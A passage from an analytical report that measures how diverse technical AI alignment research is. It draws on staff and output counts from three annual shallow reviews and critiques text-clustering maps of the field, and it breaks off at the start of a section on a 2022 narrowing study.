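The review's staff estimates, most of them ranges, give a different picture. The largest by far is for iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of models towards better outputs. Arb Research puts it at more than 500 full-time equivalents (FTEs) "in some sense", mostly on the teams at AI companies that finish a model after its main training. The review splits iterative alignment into two agendas, one for adjustment during the main training and one for adjustment after it, and lists 18 outputs in total for the two.

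| Entry | Listed outputs | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | 18 | more than 500 |
| Reverse engineering | 33 | 100–200 |
| Various redteams | 57 | 100+ |
| Capability evals | 34 | 100+ |
| Synthetic data for alignment | 8 | 50–150 |
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | 3 |

The post has no estimate for nine agendas, including debate and agent foundations. With iterative alignment counted as one entry, 64 entries remain. The calculation below uses the midpoint of each range, or the minimum where the estimate has no upper limit.

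The effective number for these 64 entries is about 17 when weighted by estimated FTEs and 36 when weighted by listed outputs. Iterative alignment has a fifth of the estimated FTEs but under 3% of the outputs.

The figure of 17 is imprecise because the estimates are rough. Using the bottom of every range gives 9, and using the top gives 24. If 1,000 people work on iterative alignment, using the middle of the other ranges gives 8. All of these are below 36, so people are more concentrated than outputs on any reading of the estimates.

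Almost all of the difference comes from one entry, iterative alignment. Without it, the effective number is 34 by people and 35 by outputs. The figure of 500 people may also include those working on the four agendas listed after iterative alignment. Adding those agendas' outputs would raise its total from 18 to 43 but hardly change the comparison. The choice between counting people and counting outputs therefore matters less than whether the everyday improvement of commercial models counts as alignment research. Nguyen and Barnett disagreed with their critics on the same question. Including this work adds one very large agenda to a field that is otherwise spread fairly evenly across many small ones.

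Three of the four smallest families also have a smaller share when we count people instead of entries, while the fourth, safety by construction, has a slightly larger one. The next table compares their shares, using only the 64 entries with estimates.

| Family | Share of listed outputs | Share of estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 24% | 44% |
| White-box safety | 29% | 26% |
| Evals | 26% | 21% |
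| Multi-agent first | 9% | 2% |
| Theory | 8% | 2% |
| Make AI solve it | 3% | 2% |
| Safety by construction | 2% | 3% |

At this level, the effective number is 3.2 when counted by people and 4.5 when counted by outputs. Theory accounts for an eighth of the agendas, 8% of the outputs and less than 2% of the people.

One reason is that each output counts as one, whether it is a blog post by a single person or a paper by a large team. The learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents covering both people and AI systems, has six outputs from about three FTEs. The safeguards agenda is much larger but has no more outputs. Another reason is that unpublished work at companies adds people but no outputs.

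The missing estimate for agent foundations makes theory's share of people too low, but probably not by much. Even 50 FTEs on agent foundations, more than on all the other theory agendas combined, would raise that share to just under 4%. This fits part of Wentworth's complaint, since few people seem to work on mathematical foundations, but a single year of data cannot show whether the share has fallen. The estimates sum to about 2,500 FTEs, which is not a headcount because the review lets the same person appear under several agendas.

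### What the review leaves out

The review uses only public information, so its authors say it is off by an unknown factor. It leaves out work that circulates in private documents or chat groups. A separate list at the end names three organisations that were active during the year but would score zero in a count of outputs, because they published nothing the team knew of: Conjecture (for its agenda on "cognitive software"), Coordinal Research and Workshop Labs.

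The search favoured papers that used the field's own vocabulary, came from one of the 120 chosen researchers, or were mentioned in posts on the two forums. It could miss a group elsewhere in computer science that studied the same problem under another name. Such work would tend to differ from the work already in the review, so omitting it probably makes the field look less diverse than it is. Arb Research cautions that the absence of a paper or researcher is weak evidence about relevance.

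Besides misuse and policy, the team deliberately left out strategy, AI rights, general capability tests and most work on restraining what AI systems can do. Arb Research adds that the review does not cover security or resilience. Including these areas would increase variety, but the effect on balance would depend on their size.

The review applies its scope inconsistently in places. It excludes misuse but has an agenda for testing whether models know how to make biological and chemical weapons. It also excludes general capability tests, yet it has an agenda for measuring progress towards human-level AI, and its third-largest agenda is capability evals. A stricter reading of the scope would remove some of the larger agendas, and a looser one would add new ones.

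### Errors in the lists

Some of the listed outputs are not research in the ordinary sense. The list for capability evals includes a funder's $40 million call for grant proposals, and the list for various redteams includes the same funder's description of research it would like to support. One of the six outputs listed for the learning-theoretic agenda is a LessWrong category page.

Other works appear twice within one agenda. "Various redteams" lists Anthropic's auditing tool Petri and a study of models acting as insider threats twice each, and "capability evals" also repeats two titles. Removing these four duplicates would raise the effective number only from 41.8 to 42.5. A few totals also weren't updated when works were added later. The entry on hyperstition, the idea that stories about AI in the training data shape how models behave, gives a total of four but lists five works.

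The credits contain mistakes too. A paper on inoculation prompting, in which trainers ask a model to misbehave so that it does not learn to misbehave unasked, has one lead author under the inoculation prompting agenda and another under synthetic data. A paper on eliciting what models know without human labels has one lead author under iterative alignment and another under synthetic data. These mistakes do not affect any count, but they suggest that nobody checked every line against the original paper.

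A reader found a more serious problem in the entry for "neglected approaches", an agenda of the company AE Studio. The reader, who seems to work there, reported that all three outputs had correct links but titles that did not exist. The entry also cited a critique that did not seem to exist, and its web address was a placeholder. The reader suspected that a language model had made up the titles and the critique, and that the team had missed it. The reader did not know how many other sections had the same problem.

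The post now gives the three real titles, and that entry's critiques field is empty. When another commenter asked how much AI had helped to write the review, the team replied that people had written all of it and pointed to its notes on language model use. According to those notes, the team used the models to collect and sort links, extract details such as titles and authors, and format the final text.

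The invented titles did not change the calculations, because the entry had three outputs both before and after the correction. Errors spread evenly over the agendas would leave each agenda's share about the same, so the effective number would also change little. Errors concentrated in certain agendas could distort the results more. If the language model tended to put doubtful papers under redteaming, for example, that agenda would look larger than it is. The team has published its data and code, so anyone could estimate the error rate by checking the link, title and choice of agenda for a random sample of listings.

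## The reviews of 2023, 2024 and 2025 compared

Judging whether alignment research is narrowing takes more than one year's list, and Arb Research's 2025 review had two predecessors. Gavin of Arb Research, who posts as technicalities, published the first with his co-author Stag in November 2023. They and three others, including Stephen McAleese, followed it with *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). The 2024 and 2025 editions came out in December, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early October 2026. A team member commented on the 2025 post that they were thinking of making the review "real-time rather than annual".

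The table shows the number of live agendas in each edition, excluding entries for whole organisations. These counts, and all figures calculated from them below, are this report's own.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live agendas | 49 | 47 | 74 |
| Separate entries for organisations | 6 | 18 | 5 |
| Links | about 200 | about 300 | about 800 |
| Main headings | understand existing models; control the thing; make AI solve it; theory | the same four, plus safety by design | black-box safety; white-box safety; safety by construction; make AI solve it; theory; multi-agent first; evals |

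At face value, the number of agendas dipped slightly and then rose by more than half.

### What happened to the agendas

The 2023 edition has 48 distinct agendas, counting activation engineering (steering a model by altering its internal signals) once, though it is listed twice. Of these, 38 are still recognisable in the 2024 edition, several under new names. "Prosaic alignment" became "iterative alignment" because the team wanted names that the people doing the work would accept. "Ambitious" mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reconstruct everything a network computes, became "good-enough" mechanistic interpretability. Two plans for formally verifying what an AI system does merged into "guaranteed safe AI", as Gavin had hoped, and moved from the theory category to "control the thing".

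Ten agendas dropped out. The 2024 team listed one of them, an Anthropic project on getting models to reason in readable English, among agendas with no public output that year. They moved another, on how language models interact, to a "graveyard" of inactive work. The other eight don't have their own entries among the live agendas. Three of these were theory projects with about five people in total.

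The 2024 edition has eleven new agendas, but the 2023 edition had already covered at least four of them within other entries. For example, it placed sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, under mechanistic interpretability. It also listed latent adversarial training, which attacks a model through its internal states, as an example of red-teaming.

For 2025 the team reorganised almost everything. The main division changed from understanding models versus controlling them to white-box versus black-box methods. Arb Research describes the new agendas as "less charisma-based" and more about types of solution. The work of Transluce, which builds tools for explaining AI systems, became the agenda "AI explanations of AIs", and the Alignment Research Center's theory work became "heuristic explanations". The team also added sections on model specifications, character training, better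 data, representation geometry and multi-agent work.

The 2025 review declared few agendas inactive. Its graveyard lists half of FAIR (Meta's AI research laboratory) and the science of evaluations. A line of research can continue after being listed there. The 2024 graveyard included the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but noted that some of its members were still working on alignment elsewhere. The 2025 review listed agent foundations as an active agenda with ten outputs.

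### Why the raw counts mislead

Each edition searched for research differently. In 2023, Gavin included anything he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on, and did not seek out academics who don't call their work alignment. The 2024 team also searched arXiv and conference papers, and collected every Alignment Forum post. The 2025 search was wider again. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360 in a year, but the 2025 review has about 800, so most of the increase must come from a more thorough search or a looser filter.

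Reviewers also split headings that become popular. The 2024 edition has two entries for evaluations, one for testing capabilities and safety and one for red-teaming, while the 2025 edition has twelve. At least nine of the twelve cover kinds of work already listed among the outputs of the two earlier entries, including tests for scheming, deliberate underperformance, hidden messages and knowledge useful in building weapons. The number of evaluation agendas therefore grew sixfold, although few new kinds of evaluation appeared.

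Other new agendas came from the miscellaneous section of the 2024 edition, which had 18 entries for organisations such as Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety, whose work did not fit under a single agenda. The team admitted that much of the "juiciest" work was there, and suspected a problem with their taxonomy or with using a tree at all. The 2025 edition spreads this kind of work over its agendas. The entry for AE Studio, for example, became the agenda "neglected approaches".

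Some changes between editions are accidents. The 2024 edition at first left out Steve Byrnes's one-person agenda on the brain circuits behind human social instincts, which had been in the 2023 edition. He mentioned this in a comment and the team put it back. Without his comment, someone comparing the two lists would have counted an active agenda as ended.

### Equal-sized samples

Larger collections tend to contain more categories, so ecologists compare sites by drawing the same number of specimens from each. We can do the same with the listings in each review. A random sample of 300 of the 772 listings in the 2025 edition, matching the size of the 2024 edition, should cover about 69 of the 74 agendas. A sample of 200, matching 2023, should cover about 63.

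Both figures are far above the 47 and 49 agendas that the earlier editions list, so the size of the collection explains only a small part of the increase. Most of it comes from changes in how the reviewers grouped or selected the research, or from real growth in its variety. Comparing equal samples cannot separate these causes, because the sampled papers keep their 2025 headings. A team that had found only 300 links would probably have used fewer headings.

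Sampling also doesn't correct for a change in where the reviewers looked. If the 2025 search found more academic papers, a random sample of its links will contain more of them too. One remedy is to compare only sources covered the same way each year. Posts on the Alignment Forum are the obvious candidate for 2024 and 2025, though comparing them would reveal little about the rest of the field.

### One scheme for all three years

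A more complete fix would be to reclassify the papers using one fixed list of agendas. The coders would not know which edition of the review each paper came from, and a second group would repeat the work to measure how often the two groups agreed. They could then draw equal samples from each year and calculate diversity at several levels of detail. The list could come from outside the reviews. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sorts research by tasks such as risk assessment, system design and verification. But the consensus also has multiple editions, so the coders would have to use the same one throughout.

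Outputs are hard to count in the 2023 and 2024 editions because there are no totals and one item can stand for any amount of work. For example, the 2023 edition lists the output of OpenAI's Superalignment team as "whole org". The agendas can still be sorted into the seven families of the 2025 edition, which means, for instance, moving work on cooperation between AI systems from theory to the multi-agent family.

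| Family | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 12 (25%) | 8 (17%) | 25 (34%) |
| White-box safety | 8 (17%) | 12 (26%) | 14 (19%) |
| Evals | 2 (4%) | 2 (4%) | 12 (16%) |
| Theory | 12 (25%) | 11 (23%) | 9 (12%) |
| Make AI solve it | 6 (13%) | 7 (15%) | 5 (7%) |
| Multi-agent first | 4 (8%) | 4 (9%) | 6 (8%) |
| Safety by construction | 4 (8%) | 3 (6%) | 3 (4%) |
| **Effective number of families** | **5.4** | **5.4** | **4.9** |

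Theory fell from 37% of agendas in 2023 to 12% in 2025 under the editions' own headings. Its 2023 share is 25% under the fixed scheme, so about half of the apparent decline came from moving agendas to other headings.

The rest of the decline may not be real either. If evals and black-box safety had kept the number of agendas they had in 2024, the 2025 edition would have 47 agendas, the same total as the year before, and theory's share would be 19% instead of 12%. That probably overcorrects, because some of the added agendas were new, such as emergent misalignment, which researchers had only recently discovered. But even the remaining drop, from eleven theory agendas to nine, could be due to merging. The 2025 heading "agent foundations" covers the study of agency and optimisation, which had at least two entries in 2024.

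Grouping agendas into families corrects for agendas that reviewers moved or renamed, but not for those they split. If every agenda counts equally, splitting one increases its family's share. Weighting agendas by papers or people would solve this, because a family's share would stay the same however finely reviewers divided it.

The two later editions share another fixed scheme, in which the team guessed which problems each agenda might help with, using a list of core alignment problems by the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad). In 2024, 17 of the 47 agendas (36%) addressed the difficulty of specifying human values, and 3 (6%) addressed the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist correction. For 2025, Arb Research counts 24 agendas (32%) and 6 agendas (8%) respectively. Both shares changed little between the two editions, even though nearly all the headings were different.

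### Following agendas by name

Tracking individual agendas does not require common headings, but someone still has to decide whether an agenda with a new name is the same one. Under a strict rule, an agenda counts as surviving if a later entry repeats its name or most of its description. Under a looser rule, it also survives if a later entry plausibly absorbed its work.

| Period | Strict rule | Loose rule |
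|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 38 of 48 (79%) | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| 2024 to 2025 | 23 of 47 (49%) | 37 of 47 (79%) |

The rate at which agendas disappeared more than doubled under the strict rule but hardly changed under the loose one. The gap between the two rules in the second period comes mostly from the switch from grouping work by team to grouping it by type of solution, which made names harder to match between editions but didn't necessarily end any work. For example, the 2024 edition lists gradient routing, a way of confining what a network learns to particular parts of it, as an output of shard theory, which studies how competing influences inside an agent shape its behaviour. The 2025 edition lists gradient routing under unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from models, and has no entry for shard theory.

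Even some of the ten agendas that fail the loose rule have not ended. Causal Incentives, which uses causal models to understand agents, has no entry among the 2025 agendas, but Arb Research names its working group among Google DeepMind's safety teams. Arb Research also lists Conjecture's cognitive software as active but without public output.

Gavin wrote in 2023 that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field, and he suspected that a couple of the current ones would still be around in 2028. By the strict rule, 20 of the 48 agendas were left after two years. At that rate, about five would remain in 2028, not far from his guess. The true number should be higher, because the strict rule counts renamed agendas as lost.

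Survival rates also ignore the size of agendas. An agenda counts as surviving whether it has grown tenfold or shrunk to one person, and losing a two-person project counts as much as losing a large one. Survival rates are therefore evidence about variety, but they cannot show whether effort is concentrating on fewer agendas.

### Counting people over time

All three editions estimate how many FTEs work on many of their agendas, so together they give a rough headcount by subfield over the three years. The next table converts ranges to single figures as before, and leaves out organisations and agendas without an estimate.

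| Estimated FTEs | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| All other agendas | 340 | 650 | 2,000 |
| Theory (included in the row above) | 26 | 44 | under 50 |
| **Effective number of agendas** | **1.8** | **2.6** | **17** |

The apparent shift in alignment research from extreme concentration to considerable diversity in two years is much too large to believe. It depends heavily on the estimate for iterative alignment, which halved between 2024 and 2025, though nothing in any of the editions suggests that half of those researchers left. The estimates for all other agendas tripled in the same year, while the field supposedly grew by a fifth. Finer headings probably account for much of this, because the same person can appear under several of them and each new entry has its own range.

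Theory's share of the people outside iterative alignment fell from about 8% in 2023 to 7% in 2024 and less than 3% in 2025. The total used to calculate these shares is too unreliable for the decline to support Wentworth's claim that work on the hardest problems is losing out. The number of theorists does not appear to have fallen, though the low ends of the 2024 ranges add up to about 13 people and the high ends to about 76, and the 2025 figure includes no estimate for agent foundations.

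A few agendas kept nearly the same description throughout, which makes their estimates easier to compare.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering (mechanistic interpretability) | about 80 | 100+ | 100–200 |
| Capability evals | about 63 | 100+ | 100+ |
| Various redteams | no estimate | 10–50 | 100+ |
| Control | about 10 | 9 | 5–50 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |

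The large empirical agendas seem to have grown by tens of people while the learning-theoretic agenda gained one. This is consistent with most newcomers joining agendas that are already large, but five agendas are too few to establish that, and the contrast is weaker in percentage terms. Between 2023 and 2024, the learning-theoretic agenda grew by 50%, from two people to three, while interpretability grew by at least 25% and capability evals by at least 59%.

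### Narrower than what?

Even with better data, it would be unclear what to compare each year's portfolio with. The effective number compares it with equal shares, and it was 5.4 for the seven families in both 2023 and 2024, so they were equally balanced in the two years by that measure. But equal shares depend on the list of categories, and there is no particular reason for safety by construction to get as many researchers as interpretability.

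Comparing each year with the one before shows that about 12% of the portfolio, measured in agendas, changed families between 2023 and 2024, even though the effective number stayed the same. Black-box safety lost share and interpretability gained it. Between 2024 and 2025 the figure was 29%, although the splitting of evals and black-box safety inflated it. This comparison is good at detecting change, but it treats the earlier portfolio as the norm, so it cannot show whether the field was already too narrow in 2023.

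The remaining option is to compare the share each kind of work has with the share it should have. Gavin did this informally in 2023, when he wrote with low confidence that mechanistic interpretability "probably has its share of people by now". Wentworth makes the same kind of comparison, and his complaint would stand even if the share of work on the core difficulties had never fallen.

This comparison requires a view about how hard alignment is. The 2024 edition sorts most of its agendas by the difficulty they are designed for, following a scheme by Richard Ngo. In the optimistic case, models reason openly and absorb human values from their training data. In the worst case, they seek power and hide their intentions from the start. Ten agendas aim only at the worst case and seven only at the optimistic one, but an estimated 1,130 FTEs work on the optimistic agendas and about 95 on the worst-case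 ones. Counting agendas alone would therefore overstate how well the field is prepared for the worst case. Without iterative alignment, the optimistic figure drops to about 130 FTEs.

Someone who expects the worst case would want far more than 95 people working on it, and would call the 2024 portfolio too narrow regardless of the previous year's. From the same numbers, someone who expects the optimistic case could conclude that most people are working where they are needed.

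## Clusters found in the text of alignment papers

The three shallow reviews are hard to compare mainly because the reviewers kept changing their headings. A computer can instead sort the papers by turning each title and abstract into a list of numbers and grouping papers whose numbers are close. People then name the groups. One program can sort every year's papers together, so nobody has to match old headings to new ones.

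### How text becomes clusters

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a neural network produces from a piece of text. The numbers work as coordinates, and the network learns to put related texts near each other. Researchers often measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

A clustering algorithm then divides the points into groups. With k-means, a common choice, the analyst first sets k, the number of clusters. The algorithm places k centres among the points and assigns each paper to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its papers, reassigns the papers, and continues until the groups stop changing. It tries to make this sum as small as possible:

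Σ_c Σ_(i in c) ‖xᵢ − m_c‖²

Here xᵢ is the position of paper i and m_c is the centre of cluster c. The smallest possible sum falls as k rises and reaches zero when every paper has its own cluster, so the sum alone cannot determine how many clusters there are. Analysts often plot it against k and choose the "elbow", the point after which adding clusters reduces the sum only slightly.

Suppose six papers lie along a line at positions 0, 2, 10, 12, 30 and 32. These positions are invented, and the results are calculated for this report.

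| k | Best clusters | Sum of squared distances | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all six together | 939 | 1.0 |
| 2 | the first four; the last two | 106 | 1.8 |
| 3 | three pairs | 6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | two pairs; two single papers | 4 | 3.6 |

On a chart, the sharpest bend is at two clusters, but adding a third cluster removes 94% of the remaining sum, so three is also a reasonable choice. The same six papers therefore have an effective number of 1.8 or 3.0, depending on how the analyst reads the chart.

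### The 2022 map

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) made an early large attempt to map the field by clustering its texts. They collected blogs, books, interview transcripts and wikis, but clustered only the two largest sources that did not duplicate each other: 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 preprints from arXiv. The preprints came from existing bibliographies, an alignment newsletter and the team's own additions. The collection ends in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the map does not show the field as it is now.

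The team made the embeddings with SPECTER, a model trained on citations between scientific papers that represents each text as 768 numbers. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead. They ran k-means on the embeddings and chose five clusters after plotting the distances between texts and their cluster centers for different values of k. They acknowledge that this choice is partly subjective. Separately, they used UMAP to reduce the 768 dimensions to two to draw the map.

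The researchers named each cluster by looking at who had written the most in it, then checked the name against the cluster's most common words. The shares below were calculated for this report. Those in the last column are upper limits, because an article by two of the top authors is counted twice.

| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Share | Written by its five most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
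| Alignment foundations | formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | 31% | 45% |
| Value alignment | learning and respecting human preferences | 670 | 21% | 25% |
| Tool alignment | systems that turn inputs into outputs, such as language models | 593 | 19% | 13% |
| Agent alignment | systems that act in an environment | 567 | 18% | 29% |
| AI governance | politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | 12% | 18% |

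The clusters contain 3,201 articles, 356 more than the two sources supposedly provided, and Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The effective number of clusters is 4.6, close to the 4.5 for the seven families of the 2025 shallow review. The match means little, because the effective number could not have exceeded five with k set to five, and setting k to ten would probably have produced a much higher figure.

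The field grew from fewer than 20 articles in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Kirchner and colleagues show each cluster's growth and changing share only in charts, without yearly figures. They report that alignment foundations is the field's historical origin and that five authors wrote up to 45% of the cluster's articles. If two or three of them had stopped writing, the cluster's share could have dropped sharply even if nobody else had changed topic.

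The 31% share in the 2022 collection is not comparable to the 0.6% that *Whose Safety?* reports for agent foundations in 2025, because most theoretical work in the collection appeared on the Alignment Forum, while *Whose Safety?* covers only conference papers. Much of the gap could come from where the papers were published.

### A classifier for missing papers

The first results showed a steep drop in alignment preprints after 2019. Kirchner and colleagues doubted that the drop was real, because their list of preprints began with a bibliography from 2020 that they had extended by hand. So they trained a classifier to find papers they had missed.

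The classifier was a logistic regression that takes a paper's embedding and returns a score from 0 to 100%. The team trained it to distinguish their 707 alignment preprints from 1,679 other papers that those preprints cited, using 80% of the papers for training and the rest for testing. On the test papers, its AUC was 0.75, meaning it ranks a randomly chosen alignment paper above a randomly chosen cited paper 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It also rejected papers on quantum physics, a much easier test.

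They then applied it to every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those that scored above 75%. That added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original number, and the drop disappeared. Alignment preprints had been growing about as fast as forum posts. An incomplete collection can therefore mislead anyone measuring narrowing, by making a growing line of work appear to be declining.

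The team chose the cutoff partly by reading individual papers, and gives no estimate of how many of the 4,621 added papers are about alignment. A classifier trained on known alignment papers also favours new papers that resemble them. It would tend to miss an agenda with unfamiliar vocabulary, which would make the field look narrower than it is.

After adding the papers, the team redrew the map, and the original five clusters were still in separate regions. This shows that the layout was stable, but the team did not rerun k-means to check whether it would find the same five clusters.

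### Two maps built from other signals

In November 2023, for *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research. They looked for AI papers whose title, abstract or keywords included a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers found by following references from 11 influential works, screened almost 2,800 candidates and kept 383.

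Their map shows terms instead of papers. They linked two terms when both appeared in the same title or abstract, left out terms that occurred in fewer than ten papers, and let the mapping program VOSviewer group the rest. It produced four clusters:

- **Human and social concerns**, the largest, with terms on trust, accountability and health.
- **Safe reinforcement learning**, on keeping agents within limits as they learn by trial and error.
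- **Supervised learning**, mostly on making classifiers accurate when their data is noisy.
- **Adversarial attacks and defences**, on inputs designed to make a model fail.

They argue that these clusters make AI safety a natural extension of older safety engineering. The search terms may have contributed to that result, since a search for "robust" will return many papers on noisy data. Because one paper can contribute terms to several clusters, the map cannot show how much research each cluster has.

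Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used citations to look for clusters of papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (in which a system infers its goal from people). They started from a map of all science made by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The map groups papers that cite each other unusually often. They used keywords to find 42 candidate clusters, narrowed these to 13 by reading 20 to 30 titles from each, and kept the 8 in which at least 40% of a random sample of papers seemed relevant.

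Of the 15,197 papers in the eight clusters, 40% are on robustness, 33% on interpretability and 27% on reward learning (calculated for this report). One cluster, almost entirely about adversarial examples, holds 29% of the papers. Toner and Acharya suggest that the topic's prestige may have drawn people away from related problems, which would mean that robustness research has narrowed. But their estimates of relevance are imprecise. For one reward-learning cluster, the main text puts the share of relevant papers at 81% and the appendix puts it at 56%, a gap larger than the stated margin of ten points.

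### Why the three maps disagree

| | Kirchner and colleagues | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Toner and Acharya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | forum posts and preprints | mostly peer-reviewed papers | papers from a map of all science |
| Meaning of safety | what alignment researchers list as alignment | any work motivated by safe AI | three chosen technical areas |
| Sign of similarity | embeddings of titles and abstracts | shared terms | citations |
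| Largest cluster | alignment foundations | human and social concerns | adversarial examples |

Alignment foundations, the largest cluster on the first map, has no counterpart on the other two, largely because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded forum posts and used mainly peer-reviewed papers. Toner and Acharya found a cluster that includes Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but they called it a "grab bag" and put it in an appendix because it did not focus on one technical area.

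The definitions of safety also conflict. Noise and outliers are the most common risk in *AI Safety for Everyone*, but *Whose Safety?* classes the robustness of narrow models as reliability, not safety. *Whose Safety?* uses a language model to sort papers by written definitions, rather than clustering them, and describes those definitions as its main design decision. Someone who clusters papers also decides what counts as safety when choosing which papers to include.

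Citations, coauthorship and text can each group the same papers differently. Researchers cite colleagues as well as relevant work, so a citation cluster may partly reflect who knows whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports 83.1% homophily when it links authors who have written together and 71.2% when it links papers that share an author. It also reports considerable overlap in the themes of safety and ethics, so a map based on text could show the two fields much closer together.

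### Maps from 2025 and 2026

Several teams have since mapped this literature or neighbouring ones with newer tools. *Mind the Gap!* also sorts its papers by text into ten clusters, using a small embedding model and k-means, but it gives the result only as a picture, without cluster sizes.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, more than in their earlier review. The safety papers include preprints from 35 research groups, among them Anthropic and Redwood Research. They clustered the papers with BERTopic, a program that groups embeddings and labels each group with its most distinctive words. They found the resulting topic maps too coarse for detailed analysis and used them only as background for a taxonomy they made by hand, which has 56 kinds of risk and 70 kinds of remedy for safety. One author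 assigned the papers to these categories, and nobody checked the assignments independently.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) covers 497 alignment papers, 206 of them purely technical. It uses word counts instead of embeddings, giving more weight to words that are frequent in one abstract but rare in the others. It then describes each abstract as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a weighted list of words. The analyst sets the number of topics, and each paper counts only under its strongest topic. Human annotators also recorded what each paper was trying to align a system with. They labelled 69 papers "underspecified" and 62 "safety".

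CSET's map has changed too. CSET redrew it in August 2021, so the clusters that Toner and Acharya described no longer existed when they published. ETO's *Research Cluster Dataset*, the documentation for the current version from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, describes nearly 92,000 clusters. Since December 2025, CSET has grouped papers by both their citations and the similarity of their titles and abstracts, and a language model now writes the clusters' titles.

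This map is poorly suited to detecting new agendas. When ETO last redrew the clusters, in 2025, it used only papers more than 1,000 days old, so nothing published after spring 2023 could have influenced them. Almost everything in the 2025 shallow review is newer than that. ETO assigns recent papers to whichever existing cluster fits them best. The map can also miss small agendas, because ETO dissolves any cluster with fewer than 50 papers. The learning-theoretic agenda produced six papers a year according to the 2025 shallow review, and at that rate an agenda would need more than eight years to reach 50.

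### Is the clustering unbiased?

Kirchner and colleagues describe their analysis as unbiased. This is fair in the sense that nobody decided in advance that governance should be a cluster or that value alignment should be larger than tool alignment, but people still made the choices that led to those results.

*Whose fairness?* (2026), a map of 692 papers on bias in AI, compared three embedding models and chose one by its silhouette score. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The chosen map scored only 0.26, which the study describes as low and as a sign of partial separation. When groups overlap this much, a different model or setting could move many papers across the boundaries. The study reran its analysis with default settings to check that its tuning had not created the result.

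ETO's clustering algorithm starts from a random seed, so the same paper can land in different clusters on different runs. ETO therefore runs it five times and ignores any citation link between papers that share a cluster in fewer than three runs. A study of narrowing could also repeat its clustering and report the range of effective numbers over many seeds, embedding models and values of k.

People also choose the clusters' names. The main text of the 2022 paper calls two clusters "agent alignment" and "tool alignment", but the appendix calls them "reinforcement learning" and "language modeling". The main-text names describe problems, while the appendix names describe techniques. Growth in "agent alignment" sounds like progress on a central safety problem, but it might only mean that more people were training robots. The cluster's most prolific author, Sergey Levine, is best known for robot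 learning.

Clustering is therefore repeatable but not neutral. Its repeatability is still useful for measuring change. If an analyst pools the papers from all years and clusters them once, the same clusters apply to every year. This avoids a possible problem with the shallow reviews, which may have made one year look more diverse by splitting its headings more finely.

### Similar words, different ideas

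A more basic problem is that embeddings measure how similar texts are, but papers in the same research agenda share methods and aims. Kirchner and colleagues themselves warn that similar articles do not necessarily share a method or an agenda.

Papers that question sparse coding, for example, use much the same vocabulary as papers that develop it, so an embedding would probably place them together. An increase in criticism would then look like growth in the agenda.

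Papers can also share a technique but have different aims. Toner and Acharya suspect much of the work in their reward-learning clusters is meant to make robots more responsive to individual users and has little connection to the danger of giving an AI system the wrong goal. They included research on robots that imitate people, but called this decision borderline.

Papers that share a method can also be spread across several clusters. In *Whose fairness?*, 87% of the papers on health fall into one cluster, but papers on fairness in graphs (networks of linked items) are split across all four, with no more than 47% in any one. The clusters mostly follow fields of application. If embeddings group alignment papers the same way, work applying one interpretability method to chatbots, robots and medical models could look like three research agendas.

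Papers can also express similar ideas in different words. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that safety and ethics researchers sometimes rediscover each other's concepts without citing each other. A text map would show their work as two distant clusters and overstate the field's disparity.

Embeddings provide the distances used in Stirling's formula. If each paper counts as its own category, the analyst can calculate D without choosing a number of clusters. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh calculated a related measure, the average similarity between safety papers and ethics papers in each year. This similarity has been rising, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics paper.

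However, they caution that AI writing tools may be part of the reason, since these tools make scientific prose more uniform. The same effect in safety research would lower D even if the ideas stayed just as varied. One check would be to have a single language model restate every abstract, old and new, in the same plain style before embedding it. If similarity still rose, writing style would be a less likely explanation.

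## A study of whether AI research as a whole narrowed

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) tracked the diversity of AI research up to August 2020, using Stirling's D and two other metrics. The papers it covers were written before AI writing tools were common, so those tools can't have made them more uniform. The study is about AI research in general, not alignment, but measuring the diversity of alignment research involves the same decisions about which papers to include, how to divide them into topics, and how to compare a year with few papers to a year with many.

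Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large datasets, came to dominate AI in the 2010s. They worried that it might crowd out other methods before its weaknesses became clear, leaving the field locked into it.

### Selecting and sorting the papers

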